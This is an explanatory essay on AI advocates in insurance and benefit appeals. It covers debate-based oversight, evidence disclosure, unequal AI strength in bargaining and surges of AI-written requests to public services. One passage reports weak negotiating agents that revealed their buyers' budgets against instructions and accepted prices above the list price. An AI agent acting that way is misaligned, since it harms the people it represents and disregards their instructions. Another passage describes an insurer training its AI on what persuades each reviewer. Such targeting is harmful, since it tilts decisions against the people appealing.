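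## Does an appeal meet the conditions that debate needs?

The research on debate applies to an appeal only where the appeal meets the same conditions. In the experiments and theorems, both debaters could see the evidence. The dispute broke down into small steps, and the judge could usually tell whether a small step was right. The question had a correct answer, the judge had no stake in it, and one debater's win was the other's loss. Marta's appeal comes close to meeting all of these conditions, but small changes to her case would remove them.

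### Marta's appeal as a debate

Marta's insurer refused to pay for an MRI scan because her file showed no physiotherapy. Suppose the coverage rule asks for six weeks of physiotherapy on the same knee within the past six months. The insurer's AI defends the refusal against Marta's advocate, and a human reviewer decides:

1. The insurer's AI claims that the plan doesn't cover the scan. It gives two supporting claims: the plan requires physiotherapy first, and Marta has had none.
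2. The advocate accepts the requirement, which is in the policy, and disputes the claim that she has had none.
3. The insurer's AI divides that claim in two. No clinic in its network treated her knee, and no clinic elsewhere did.
4. The advocate disputes the claim about clinics elsewhere. It produces a record from one of them that lists seven weekly sessions between 2 March and 13 April.
5. The insurer's AI can still object that the record is false, that it concerns a different complaint or that the course was too short. The reviewer settles these points by reading the dates and the diagnosis, or by phoning the clinic.

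The reviewer can settle a much larger claim by checking one item, as with payment 803 in the ledger. The reviewer doesn't have to read the rest of Marta's file, understand the insurer's model or decide whether an MRI is good medicine for a sore knee. If Marta had never had the treatment, her advocate would have no genuine record to produce, and a phone call would expose an invented one.

If Marta had 600 pages of records from four clinics and the rule had a dozen exceptions, a contest between AIs would add more than a two-line letter would. A reviewer with ten minutes would depend on the AIs to find the page that matters. The judges in the hidden-story experiments were in a similar position, but software had verified the quotations they saw. An appeal needs a similar check, such as records that the clinics send directly to the reviewer.

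### Evidence that only one side has

Marta could get the decisive record herself, but in many disputes the institution has it, and even a skilled advocate may never see it. Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 17 people in US public defence, which provides lawyers for defendants who can't afford one. The interviews were about software that helps the government convict people, including facial recognition, gunshot detection and probabilistic genotyping, which estimates how well a complex DNA sample fits a suspect.

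Some lawyers could not tell that software had played a part. An officer may run a photo through facial recognition, choose one of the suggested faces and show it to a witness among five others. If the witness picks that face, the prosecution relies on the witness and never introduces the software's result as evidence, so the defence usually can't get a hearing on whether the software is reliable.

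Other records did not exist. One interviewee asked a software company for its bug reports and learned that it had none. Another said that police had to keep only a screenshot of the first eight of about 200 facial recognition results.

Companies withheld further information as trade secrets. One interviewee described a non-disclosure agreement so strict that an expert who found a fault might have needed the company's permission to tell the court.

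Defenders also had trouble testing the software. Genotyping software compares two explanations of a DNA sample, and laboratories often ran only the pair the prosecution proposed. A defender could ask for another run, but some laboratories told the prosecutor about these requests, which revealed the defence's strategy. An AI advocate that asked an insurer to rerun its model on corrected data would face the same problem, because each request would show the insurer what the advocate suspected.

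Better arguments would not have solved these problems, but an AI could have helped with others. Some lawyers missed probabilistic genotyping in laboratory reports because they didn't know which terms to look for. Independent experts were scarce and overworked, and many people with the relevant knowledge worked for the government or the software companies. One defender said that having an expert in the office was "night and day" compared with having none. An AI advocate might supply some of that expertise, but it would still need access to the evidence.

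Even a successful challenge could leave the software untested. When defenders came close to exposing a weakness, prosecutors or companies sometimes withdrew the evidence, or prosecutors offered a better plea deal. This helped the client, but the next defendant faced the same software with a lawyer who had learned little about it. Similarly, an insurer could approve Marta's scan as soon as her advocate asked awkward questions, and keep using the same model on everyone else.

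Jin and Salehi did not interview judges, prosecutors or laboratory staff, and 17 interviews are too few to show how common these obstacles are. But criminal defendants have a lawyer and formal rights to see evidence, while most people who appeal an insurance refusal have less legal help and weaker rights to see evidence. Marta's advocate would probably face at least as much difficulty unless the law gave it better access to records.

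### A score that nobody can explain

Suppose the insurer refuses the scan for a different reason. Its model estimates a 31 percent chance that the scan would change Marta's treatment, and the insurer pays only when the estimate is above 40 percent. The model has millions of weights, and nobody can explain in words why they produce that estimate.

A debate could establish whether the model produced that number. The calculation is a long chain of multiplications and additions, and the advocate could point to a single faulty step for the reviewer to check. But a model can do its arithmetic correctly and still give the wrong probability. Neither AI knows the true probability for Marta, and there may be no single mistake to find. If thousands of weights are each slightly off, the insurer's defence becomes an obfuscated argument.

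The insurer's AI might produce reasons anyway, such as Marta's age and how recently the pain began. These would come from a separate explanation method and might not be what drove the model. Leofante and colleagues therefore want explanations to be faithful, meaning they reflect the model's actual reasoning, and robust, meaning people with similar data get similar explanations. If an explanation isn't faithful, the advocate could refute every reason in it without showing anything wrong with the score.

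The advocate could still look for false data or for relevant facts that the model ignored. To challenge the score itself, it could ask whether equally good models disagree about Marta. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, such disagreement is likely when the estimates all lie close to the threshold, with some above and some below it, or when they are spread widely on both sides. If 25 of 100 comparable models put Marta above 40 percent, the chance of error is at least about 25 percent.

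Getting that figure would be difficult. The insurer would have to train the other models and choose them at random, without looking at Marta's data. Otherwise either side could favour models that gave the answer it wanted. The estimate also assumes that the data about Marta are correct. Even then, the reviewer would have to decide whether a 25 percent chance of error is enough to reverse a refusal, which neither the models nor a debate about them can settle.

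### A question without a correct answer

The question about the risk score has a correct answer, although perhaps nobody knows it when the insurer decides. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who looks certain to default, then wins the lottery and repays. Refusing the loan would have been a mistake, but no evidence available at the time could have shown this.

Some questions have no correct answer. Suppose Marta has had no physiotherapy, and the plan lets a reviewer waive the requirement if waiting would cause "undue hardship". She looks after her disabled father and has to lift him every day. The two AIs can argue about how often she lifts him, how long physiotherapy would take and whether a relative could help, and the reviewer can check each point. But they may agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the hardship is undue. Two careful reviewers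 could reach different decisions without either making a factual mistake.

Debate depends on it being harder to defend a lie than to refute one, but neither side in an appeal has to lie. The more persuasive side would have an advantage, and nothing in the process would favour the better answer.

An advocate can still turn part of the question into one of fact. If the insurer had waived the requirement for eight of the last ten people who cared for a parent, Marta's advocate could show that refusing her was inconsistent. The advocate would need the insurer's past decisions to show this, so the problem of access remains.

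*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) proposes that in such cases people decide what matters and an AI connects claims to evidence. A language model sets out the arguments and the links between them, and a separate program then applies fixed rules to work out which arguments stand. In the paper's medical example, the system recommends a drug, and a doctor adds that the patient has a condition that makes it unsafe. The program recalculates and may reverse the recommendation.

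In Marta's case, the reviewer would decide how heavily the strain of caring for her father should count, and the program would show what follows from that decision. This would make the reviewer's judgment easier to see and challenge, but it couldn't prove that the judgment was correct. The proposal also might not save people time, because checking the AI's arguments could take longer than working without them.

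Marta might also object to the rule itself and think nobody should have to do physiotherapy before a scan. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out disputes of this kind, such as whether a school should punish students for using AI in an exam. A reviewer whose job is to apply the rule can't change it, however well an advocate argues.

### Judges in real appeals

In debate experiments, the judges gain nothing by favouring one side, but Marta's first reviewer works for the company that would have to pay for the scan. An outside reviewer would be more independent, but formal independence may not be enough.

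Several of Jin and Salehi's interviewees thought that judges deferred too readily to prosecutors and police. One said that judges in their area were appointed and might not be reappointed if they rejected a tool that the police called necessary. Some judges admitted results from genotyping software because they trusted ordinary DNA tests, although experts dispute how reliable the software is on complex mixtures.

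Judges and jurors also struggled with steps that look small. Genotyping software produces a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the DNA evidence is under one explanation than under another. It doesn't give the probability that the suspect is guilty. One interviewee described jurors hearing a ratio of "800 octillion" and taking it to mean certainty. An advocate can explain the difference, but this only helps if the judge understands the explanation.

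An opponent can also make a judge less accurate. Fluet and Lanzi (2021) analyse cross-examination, in which one side questions the other's witness. It can expose a liar, but it can make a truthful witness look dishonest, so it doesn't necessarily improve decisions. The insurer's AI could make Marta's genuine record look suspicious by dwelling on a missing signature.

Mistakes also matter more in an appeal than in debate training, where a judge's random errors tend to average out over thousands of debates. A reviewer who misreads one record in ten might be good enough to train an AI, but would get one in ten appeals wrong if each depended on a single record, and most people would have few chances to try again.

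### When opposed advocates bring out the truth

Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the decision-maker wants the right answer, as a bank does when it looks for customers who will repay. They leave open who should supply the evidence when the two sides' interests conflict. Economists have studied that situation since the 1980s and have identified conditions under which the conflict helps the judge.

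Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, consider parties who can hide evidence but can't forge it. If the insurer alone presents Marta's file, a reviewer who knows what the file should contain, and what the insurer wants, can assume the worst about anything missing. The insurer then gains nothing by hiding a page, and the reviewer doesn't need an opposing advocate.

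A reviewer who doesn't know what information to expect won't notice when some is missing. Adding more interested parties generally isn't enough to help, because they may all want to hide the same fact. But it can be enough if their interests are so opposed that one side will want to reveal whatever the other hides. For everything to come out, at least one party must want the judge to know the truth, whatever it is (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011, *Competition in Persuasion*). According to Iossa and Palumbo (2002), in *Decision Rules and Information Provision*, the result applies to parties who are perfectly informed.

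Marta's missing record fits this condition well, because she knows about her physiotherapy, can prove it and wants the reviewer to know. The insurer's tests of its own model don't fit. Marta would want to reveal a bad result, but she hasn't seen the results. The reviewer would then have to treat the insurer's silence as a bad sign, and the judges whom the public defenders described were seldom that sceptical. An appeals assistant supplied by the insurer could also break the condition if it had no interest in revealing what the insurer hides.

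In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two companies sell competing drugs, and each can reveal only how well its own drug works. If both stay silent, each sells to 25 percent of potential customers. If both reveal, each sells to 34 percent, because some cautious customers will buy only a drug that they know works. But if only one reveals, it sells to 20 percent and its rival sells to 40 percent, so both stay silent. If each company could also reveal how well the other's drug worked, full disclosure would be a stable outcome. For appeals, this suggests that an advocate must be able to produce evidence about the institution's system as well as about its client.

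Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that neither side can drown out the other's evidence with useless messages. This is harder to assume when an AI can write a hundred pages in a minute and a human has to read them.

### Two advocates or one neutral investigator

Milgrom and Roberts ask whether parties will reveal what they know. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask who will gather the information in the first place. They assume that searching takes effort, that the employer can't see how hard an investigator works, that pay can depend only on the final decision, and that the investigators themselves don't care who wins.

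Dewatripont and Tirole conclude that employing two opposing advocates either produces more information or costs less than employing one neutral investigator. Suppose one investigator looks for reasons both to cover a treatment and to refuse it, and earns a bonus if the evidence is strong enough to justify one decision or the other. Strong evidence on both sides cancels out, so the investigator earns no bonus, just as if they had found nothing. An investigator who has found evidence for one side therefore has little reason to look for evidence for the other. If two advocates are each paid for winning, both have a reason to search.

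This supports giving Marta an advocate of her own, but AI may weaken the argument. The argument assumes that searching takes a lot of effort and that the investigator's employer can't see that effort. If a neutral AI could search all the records for a few cents and log what it had checked, a single investigator would lose much of its disadvantage. The insurer's own reviewer isn't neutral, though, because the insurer benefits from refusals.

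The usual objection to advocates is that they hide whatever hurts their side. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) describes the choice of court procedure as one between two pieces of biased information and one unbiased piece. Iossa and Palumbo make the comparison fairer by giving the neutral investigator two searches as well. Suppose the truth favours Marta and each search has a 60 percent chance of finding decisive evidence:

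| Who finds the evidence | Chance | Two advocates | Neutral investigator with the same two searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both searches | 36% | Judge sees it | Judge sees it |
| Only the search by Marta's side | 24% | Judge sees it | Judge sees it |
| Only the search by the insurer's side | 24% | Judge doesn't see it | Judge sees it |
| Neither search | 16% | Nothing to see | Nothing to see |

The neutral investigator gives the judge decisive evidence 84 percent of the time, while the two advocates do so 60 percent of the time. The difference comes from cases where the insurer's side finds the evidence and withholds it.

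Iossa and Palumbo then consider a biased judge whose decision the losing side can appeal. Each party knows that its opponent would conceal anything damaging, so it has more reason to look for evidence that the judge decided wrongly, which makes a biased judge more likely to be caught. Iossa and Palumbo conclude that opposed parties are more useful when the judge has wide discretion, and that a neutral investigator is more useful when fixed rules limit the judge's choices.

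Advocates may be more useful when a reviewer has discretion than when a rule is fixed, which is almost the reverse of what debate theory suggests. Debate works best on the fixed physiotherapy rule, but a neutral official who could see every clinic's records might settle that dispute without advocates. Debate can't find the right answer about "undue hardship", but an advocate could still make it harder for a biased reviewer to misuse the discretion that the term allows. However, Iossa and Palumbo's model makes discretion look better than it otherwise would, because it assumes that the judge always learns the truth from the hearing, even when neither side has proof.

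### Equal time and costly evidence

Advocates can also mislead a judge without hiding any single decisive fact. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao, 2026) studies two advocates who choose which observations to show. If one shows only 9s and the other shows the same number of 4s, the average of what they show is 6.5. If the full set contained eighty 4s and twenty 9s, the true average would be 5. Marta's advocate and the insurer's AI could each cite five real studies about early MRI scans, and a reviewer who took the midpoint between them could still be far from the overall evidence. Giving both sides equal time doesn't solve this, because the reviewer also needs to know what each side left out.

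Showing evidence can cost money as well. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) models parties who hold different pieces of evidence and can hide but not forge them. Suppose a specialist has a mildly favourable opinion of Marta's case and charges $200 to put it in writing. If nobody opposes Marta, she may pay, because the reviewer will otherwise be suspicious of her silence. If the insurer's AI is also presenting evidence, or conspicuously failing to, she expects the reviewer to get somewhat closer to the truth without her help. The letter is then worth less to her, so she may not buy it. The insurer faces the same choice, so a reviewer can be worse off with two opposed advocates than with one.

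AI could make evidence cheaper to prepare. If it cost nothing, each side would reveal as much as it would have alone, and the problem would disappear. But Kartik and colleagues show that when two parties compete, the judge can end up worse off if the cost falls but not to zero. The same fall would help a judge who heard only one party.

Penalties for hiding evidence have the opposite effect. Kartik and colleagues mention the $70 million fine that a US regulator imposed on Honda in 2015 for not reporting hundreds of death and injury claims. Under such penalties, each side has more reason to disclose its evidence if the other does, and adding an advocate always helps the judge. Marta's advocate would therefore be more useful to the reviewer if the insurer risked a penalty for leaving relevant pages out of her file.

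## What happens when the institution's AI is stronger than the person's?

Marta may appeal against an insurer once in her life, while her insurer answers appeals every day and can afford a better AI than hers. The law professor Marc Galanter described this kind of imbalance in his 1974 paper *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*. He divided the parties to legal disputes into "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, and "repeat players", who handle many similar cases. Someone injured in a car accident is a one-shotter, and the insurance company they claim against is a repeat player. Galanter argued that a legal system can favour the repeat player even when its rules treat both alike.

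### Advantages that an AI advocate could remove

Galanter lists nine advantages, some of which overlap. Applied to Marta's dispute, they look roughly like this:

| Repeat player's advantage | In Marta's dispute | Could an AI advocate remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise and a low cost per case | The insurer's staff and software know the rules | Largely |
| Knowing which rules matter in practice, and paying to enforce them | The insurer watches every deadline that helps it | Largely |
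| Familiarity with officials | The insurer knows the reviewers | Partly, if it learns from many users' appeals |
| A reputation for fighting | The insurer can refuse to settle, to discourage others | Partly, if its maker is known to pursue cases |
| Writing the terms and building the record | The insurer drafted the policy and keeps the file | No |
| Playing the odds | The insurer can lose one scan among thousands | No |
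| Shaping the rules | The insurer can lobby, and choose which cases to fight | No |

Galanter asked the same question about human lawyers. He concluded that specialists representing people who rarely go to court can match the other side's expertise, but can't write the contract, accept a loss in one case to do better over many, or influence the rules on their clients' behalf.

Galanter's example of shaping the rules is a series of lawsuits between car manufacturers and their dealers. A manufacturer might spend $40,000 of its lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because it wanted a ruling that would help it later. It could settle the cases in which the facts favoured the dealer and fight the others, so the courts mostly saw cases it was likely to win. Marta's insurer could likewise approve her scan to avoid a ruling against its physiotherapy rule. Her advocate could not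 sensibly refuse, because a loyal advocate has to put her scan ahead of other patients' interest in a ruling. He notes that professional ethics stop lawyers from sacrificing one client's case to help a later client, though a company may sacrifice its own cases.

An AI advocate would probably help most with rules that already favour the person. After tenants in Detroit gained new defences against eviction, such as the landlord's breach of duty, they raised them in only 3 percent of cases, and landlords got everything they asked for in 97 percent. The researchers believed many more tenants had a valid defence. An AI advocate with information about these defences could have raised them for those tenants.

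Galanter expected more from organising one-shotters into groups than from giving each a better lawyer. He quotes a lawyer for welfare claimants who said the welfare office could buy off one case without changing anything, but buying off a thousand would change how it worked. A company or charity that ran AI advocates for thousands of patients could put an insurer in a similar position if the patients agreed to pool information from their cases.

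Galanter called his essay speculative, though he cited a study of 7,900 civil cases in three cities in which businesses and government bodies won more often than individuals. *The Two Motifs of "Why the Haves Come Out Ahead"* reports that a large body of later research confirms that repeat players are relatively successful. Much of that research compares organisations with individuals, and the two differ in more than experience. *'To Have and Have Not'*, which uses historical court records, found that repeat players also tended to be wealthier. *A Classic at 25* questions how much the advantage in court matters, arguing that winning there has relatively little to do with why powerful people do well in life.

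AI could also add to the repeat player's advantages. TaxProf Blog's *The AI Arms Race in Supreme Court Litigation May Be Asymmetric* (2026) notes that US Supreme Court justices, who may each hear 70 cases a term for more than two decades, leave a much larger public record than any advocate. AI should therefore help advocates predict the justices more than it helps the justices predict advocates, and the post warns that the gains may go mainly to repeat players and parties with money. An insurer with thousands of past appeal decisions could train its AI on what persuades each reviewer, using records that Marta's advocate may never see.

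### When unequal agents bargain

The best evidence on what happens when one side has a stronger AI comes from bargaining over prices, not from appeals. In December 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long market for 69 of its employees in San Francisco. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave.
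2. Anthropic turned each interview into instructions for that person's agent and gave everyone a budget of $100.
3. The agents advertised items, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting anybody.
4. This happened in four parallel markets with the same people and goods. In two of them every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model.
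5. The participants saw the results of all four markets and answered a survey. Only then did they learn which market was real and exchange the goods.

The real market, in which everyone had Opus, produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. To measure the model's effect, Anthropic compared prices for the 161 items that sold in at least two markets. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. Each gap was more than a tenth of the average price, which was about $20. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. The same seller sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 when represented by Opus and $38 when represented by Haiku.

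The people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus to make chance an unlikely explanation, so the survey could have missed a moderate preference.

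Some participants told their agents to bargain aggressively, and others asked for a friendly approach. Aggressive instructions had no clear effect on prices or sales after Anthropic accounted for those sellers' higher asking prices. The participants all worked for an AI company and had little at stake. Anthropic also cautions that Opus may have found better opportunities to trade, in which case the price gaps would overstate its skill at haggling.

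In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated larger purchases by having nine models bargain over 50 real products, including cars, electronics and homes. The buyer's agent had a budget, and only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. Compared with deals in which both sides used DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models in the test, buyers with a weaker model paid 1 to 2 percent more, and sellers with a weaker model received 7 to 14 percent less.

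The seller's model affected the price much more than the buyer's did. Changing the buyer's model against a weak seller moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, while changing the seller's model against a weak buyer moved it by up to 14.9. Only the seller had private information, though the experiment doesn't show whether that caused the difference. In an appeal, the insurer usually has the private information.

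Weak agents also made mistakes that a seller needed no skill to exploit. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its buyer's budget in almost 12 percent of cases. Other agents revealed their buyer's budget when the seller asked, despite instructions to avoid this, and then accepted prices above the list price. An advocate could similarly tell the insurer about a weakness in Marta's case that nobody had asked about. These models are far behind current ones, but people who rely on free or small models may still have agents that make such errors.

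*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports a newer experiment in which models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba conducted 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, each between a buyer who knew the likely demand and a seller who didn't. One side accepted a contract that lost it money in 19.2 percent of negotiations between the weakest models, 0.6 percent of those between mid-range models, and none between the strongest. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weaker models. Marta's advocate could have a similar check that rejects any offer worth less than what the policy already guarantees her.

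But the more capable agent did not always get the better deal. Among OpenAI's models, replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini reduced the buyer's share of the deal's value from 37.9 to 35.2 percent. When the strongest models of different companies negotiated with each other, Alibaba's kept 27 percent as a seller, while Google's kept 48 percent. Instructions also mattered more than in Anthropic's market. How much each agent was supposed to mind delay explained 90 percent of the variation that the experiment's design produced in the split. A user may therefore gain more from telling an agent that it can wait than from telling it to be aggressive.

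It isn't clear that stronger agents win by understanding their opponents better. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that AI negotiators could work out what the other side wanted but did not reliably use this to get better deals. Opening offers influenced the result much more. This fits an example from Anthropic's market, where Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and got $65 after several buyers competed for it, while Haiku asked $40 for the same stone and got $35.

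### From a market to a hearing

The price gaps can't be used to estimate how many appeals a weaker advocate would lose. In a market, no price is correct and both sides must agree to the deal, but in an appeal someone else decides, and they are supposed to apply a rule. The insurer's AI might persuade Marta's advocate to accept less money for a bicycle, but it can't change the fact that she had seven sessions of physiotherapy.

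They are more relevant to disputes that end before anybody rules on them. Galanter points out that courts have far more cases than they can hear in full, which pushes people to settle, and that delay helps whoever already has the money. Marta's insurer might offer to pay for an X-ray if she drops her appeal. Her advocate would then be bargaining, and a weak one might accept too little. It could act as if delay didn't matter, but Marta would still be waiting with a sore knee.

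People contesting a decision probably wouldn't notice that their advocate was weaker either. Anthropic's volunteers could compare four versions of the same market and still rated the worse deals as fair. Marta would have only one result, so if she lost, she couldn't tell whether her case or her advocate was weak.

### A simple contest

A formula can show what unequal strength might do to a hearing. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let *m* be the merit of Marta's case, meaning her chance of winning if both sides argue equally well. Let *a* be the strength of her advocate and *b* the strength of the insurer's AI. Her chance of winning is

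*ma* / (*ma* + (1 − *m*)*b*)

Suppose *m* is 0.7, so that she should win 70 percent of the time. Give a strength of 1 to a side without AI.

| What has happened | Marta's side (*a*) | Insurer's side (*b*) | Marta's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side uses AI | 1 | 1 | 70% |
| The insurer starts using AI | 1 | 4 | 37% |
| Marta gets an equally good AI | 4 | 4 | 70% |
| The insurer upgrades | 4 | 12 | 44% |
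| Marta's side matches it | 12 | 12 | 70% |

Only the ratio of the two strengths matters. In the second row, for example, Marta's chance is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 4), or 37 percent. Her chance falls below 50 percent once the insurer's AI is more than about 2.3 times as strong as hers, because the ratio then exceeds the 7 to 3 odds in favour of her case.

Under the formula, both sides also have a reason to keep upgrading. If the scan costs $1,000, increasing the strength of the insurer's AI from 4 to 12 raises the insurer's chance of not paying from 30 to 56 percent, which is worth about $260 per appeal. Marta's side then has a similar reason to catch up. Once it does, her chance is back at 70 percent, where it stood before anyone bought an AI, and both sides have paid for two rounds of upgrades.

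Marta could not keep up with the insurer's AI on her own. A $1 million upgrade adds only $10 to the cost of each appeal for an insurer that handles 100,000 of them, but no patient would pay $1 million to win a scan. A company that makes AI advocates for 100,000 patients could spread the cost in the same way. Marta's chances would then depend on how much that company was willing to spend to keep up with the insurer.

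A stronger advocate doesn't always make the result fairer, either. If Marta had a weak case, with *m* at 0.3, and an AI four times as strong as the insurer's, she would win 63 percent of the time. In this model, results follow merit only when the two sides' AIs are about equally strong.

### When one fact decides the case

The formula's weak point is its assumption that strength always matters. If the insurer's AI were 100 times as strong as Marta's, the formula predicts that she would win only about 2 percent of the time, even with a good case. This is hard to believe for an appeal about physiotherapy. Once a competent and honest reviewer has a genuine record showing enough sessions on the right knee, a stronger AI has little left to argue.

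To allow for this, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that Marta's advocate finds and proves a fact that settles the case, and the formula applies only if it fails to do so. Against an insurer's AI three times as strong as hers, her chance of winning rises from 44 to about 72 percent. Against one 100 times as strong, it is still 51 percent. Her advocate now mainly has to be good enough to find the record, understand why it matters and submit it in time, rather than match the insurer's AI.

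There is some evidence for such a threshold. In the trials of free legal help, lawyers made little difference to unemployment appeals but a large difference in the first eviction study, where a tenant could lose by missing a defence. Detroit's tenants seem to have had the same problem. In these settings, raising the right point with the judge may have mattered more than arguing it very well.

A polished document seems to add little to a weak claim. *The New Pro Se* (2026) studied complaints that people without lawyers filed in US federal civil courts. The complaints that the researchers flagged as AI-written cited far more sources than the rest, but courts were more likely to dismiss them, and the people who filed them won no more often. This doesn't show that AI makes a good case worse, because the people who used it may have had weaker cases to begin with.

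The threshold also depends on the reviewer and the rule. A strong AI could raise so many irrelevant objections that a hurried reviewer misses the physiotherapy record. The decisive fact may also be in the insurer's own files, where even a very capable advocate can't get it. Some disputes have no decisive fact. If Marta's appeal depends on whether her father's care makes the wait an "undue hardship", the original formula is probably a better guide, because each side can always improve its argument.

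### Unequal access to agents

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, describe how differences between people's AI agents could affect power and outcomes across society. They separate three kinds of difference:

- Availability is whether someone can use an agent at all. An agent may be on sale and still be useless to a person who can't afford it, doesn't speak its language or doesn't know how to direct it.
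- Quality includes intelligence, speed, reliability, temperament and the ability to use outside tools and databases. Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and access to tools to matter most for inequality.
- Quantity is how many agents someone can run at once. Several modest agents can sometimes beat one better agent, especially if they use different models and tools, but adding near-identical copies soon stops helping.

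An insurer is likely to lead on all three. It can run many agents on every file and connect them to its own records, while Marta's advocate may have to work from a scanned letter. She could cheaply narrow the gap in quantity, for example by having two different models check the same file, but she can't buy access to the insurer's database.

Sharp and colleagues think agents won't necessarily widen existing gaps. AI models have been getting cheaper to run. If the gains from better models also taper off, a basic agent may be good enough for most tasks, even though richer users have better ones. Agents that fill in forms and claim benefits automatically could help poorer people most, because paperwork burdens them more. There is also evidence that inexperienced workers benefit more than experienced ones from using AI as a tool, but Sharp and colleagues doubt that this would hold for agents that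 do the whole job.

Companies will probably offer basic agents widely and charge more for those that plan better, work more reliably or connect to more tools. This might matter less for appeals than it sounds, because a basic agent could probably win most cases that depend on a missing record. Premium agents would help most in disputes about discretion and in complicated medical cases, where the most money is often at stake.

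According to Sharp and colleagues, the law isn't well prepared for this kind of inequality because the harm may build up through many small disadvantages without any single clear wrong. The principle of equality of arms has the same difficulty, because it is harder for a tribunal to see that one side's AI was slightly worse in each of 10,000 appeals than to see that one side had no lawyer.

Sharp and colleagues suggest that justice might require everyone to have an agent of adequate quality, even if some people have better ones. Under the contest model, a guaranteed minimum would protect people like Marta, whose cases depend on a fact that a competent agent can find. It would do less for someone arguing about hardship, because the insurer could keep upgrading its AI after the minimum was set.

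## What happens when everyone can appeal at almost no cost?

If everyone who received a refusal had a competent AI advocate, many more people would appeal, and someone would have to review those appeals. Suppose an insurer makes 100,000 decisions a year and a reviewer needs half an hour for each appeal. If people appeal 1 percent of the decisions, the insurer needs 500 hours of review, about a third of a full-time job. If they appeal 20 percent, it needs 10,000 hours, about six full-time jobs. An insurer that still paid for only 500 hours could spend 90 seconds on each appeal, or it could keep spending half an hour and add 19,000 appeals to its backlog every year.

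### Effort as a filter

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) argue in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* that AI could greatly reduce the effort of dealing with public services. Saving people even a little effort can raise demand. After Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, requests rose by 33 percent.

In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, the consultant Tom Loosemore argues that many British services stay affordable only because they are so frustrating that people who qualify give up. He asked an AI agent whether his home was in the right council tax band, which determines how much local property tax he pays. The agent reported that his band was higher than all his neighbours' and suggested next steps. He stopped there, but estimates that a complete appeal would have taken one click and cost about 12p.

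An extra step can keep many people from appealing. People who dispute a decision about personal independence payment (PIP), a British disability benefit, must ask the government department that made it to reconsider before they can go to a tribunal. According to the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British economic research institute, the department refused 74 percent of the requests it reconsidered in 2025–26, and only 44 percent of the people it refused went on to appeal. Of those who did, 65 percent won (*What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?*, July 2026).

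Nobody knows how the others would have done at the tribunal, and their cases may have been weaker. But if AI advocates had appealed all of them, the tribunal would have received nearly 200,000 PIP appeals that year instead of 87,000.

### Surges that officials blame on AI

Schmitz and colleagues call this kind of surge agentic flooding. They define it as an increase in the number or complexity of requests to a government service that AI agents cause and that strains the service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents if they can use tools such as web search. To find examples, they used AI models to search for evidence:

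1. They chose 12 countries and 13 areas of government, such as benefits, tax and the courts. For each combination, a Gemini model from Google proposed services that might be affected, 2,288 in all.
2. One of the researchers removed unlikely candidates, which left 2,210.
3. A smaller Gemini model gathered evidence on each service, and the larger one criticised the result, for up to five rounds.
4. The researcher checked each case and made the final decision.

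Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and a statement by the government body or a reputable outside source that AI was responsible. The search found 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. Officials attributed the change to AI in 58 of them, and only outside sources, such as news organisations, did so in the other 26.

Requests became longer or more complex in 76 of the cases and more numerous in 50. In 87 percent of cases, people used AI to write text and then submitted it themselves. Some letters to German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, were more than 4,000 pages long. The researchers found no sign yet of AI agents using government websites on their own.

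Schmitz and colleagues state that their data can't show that AI caused the surges or how common such surges are. Only 25 of the cases have yearly figures, and some of those figures began rising before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The researchers argue that any other explanation would require officials in many places to have made the same mistake independently. But the officials' mistakes might not be independent, because they read similar news and blaming AI is more comfortable than blaming their own bad decisions. The evidence that AI made letters longer is better than the evidence that it increased their number, because officials can see the AI's style on the page.

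Schmitz and colleagues mention a 55 percent rise in caseload at some German social courts in 2025, but according to Neue Richtervereinigung (2026), a German judges' association, this figure covers only urgent applications in one state, North Rhine-Westphalia. The social court in Duisburg, in the same state, also blames AI for a jump in urgent cases. But its total of open cases grew by only 4.4 percent, and the average case took 13.65 months, down from 14.8 the year before, according to the Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026). Bavaria's government attributes a slight rise in social court cases there to new laws, a weak economy and stricter decisions on benefits, according to a document of the state parliament, the Bayerischer Landtag.

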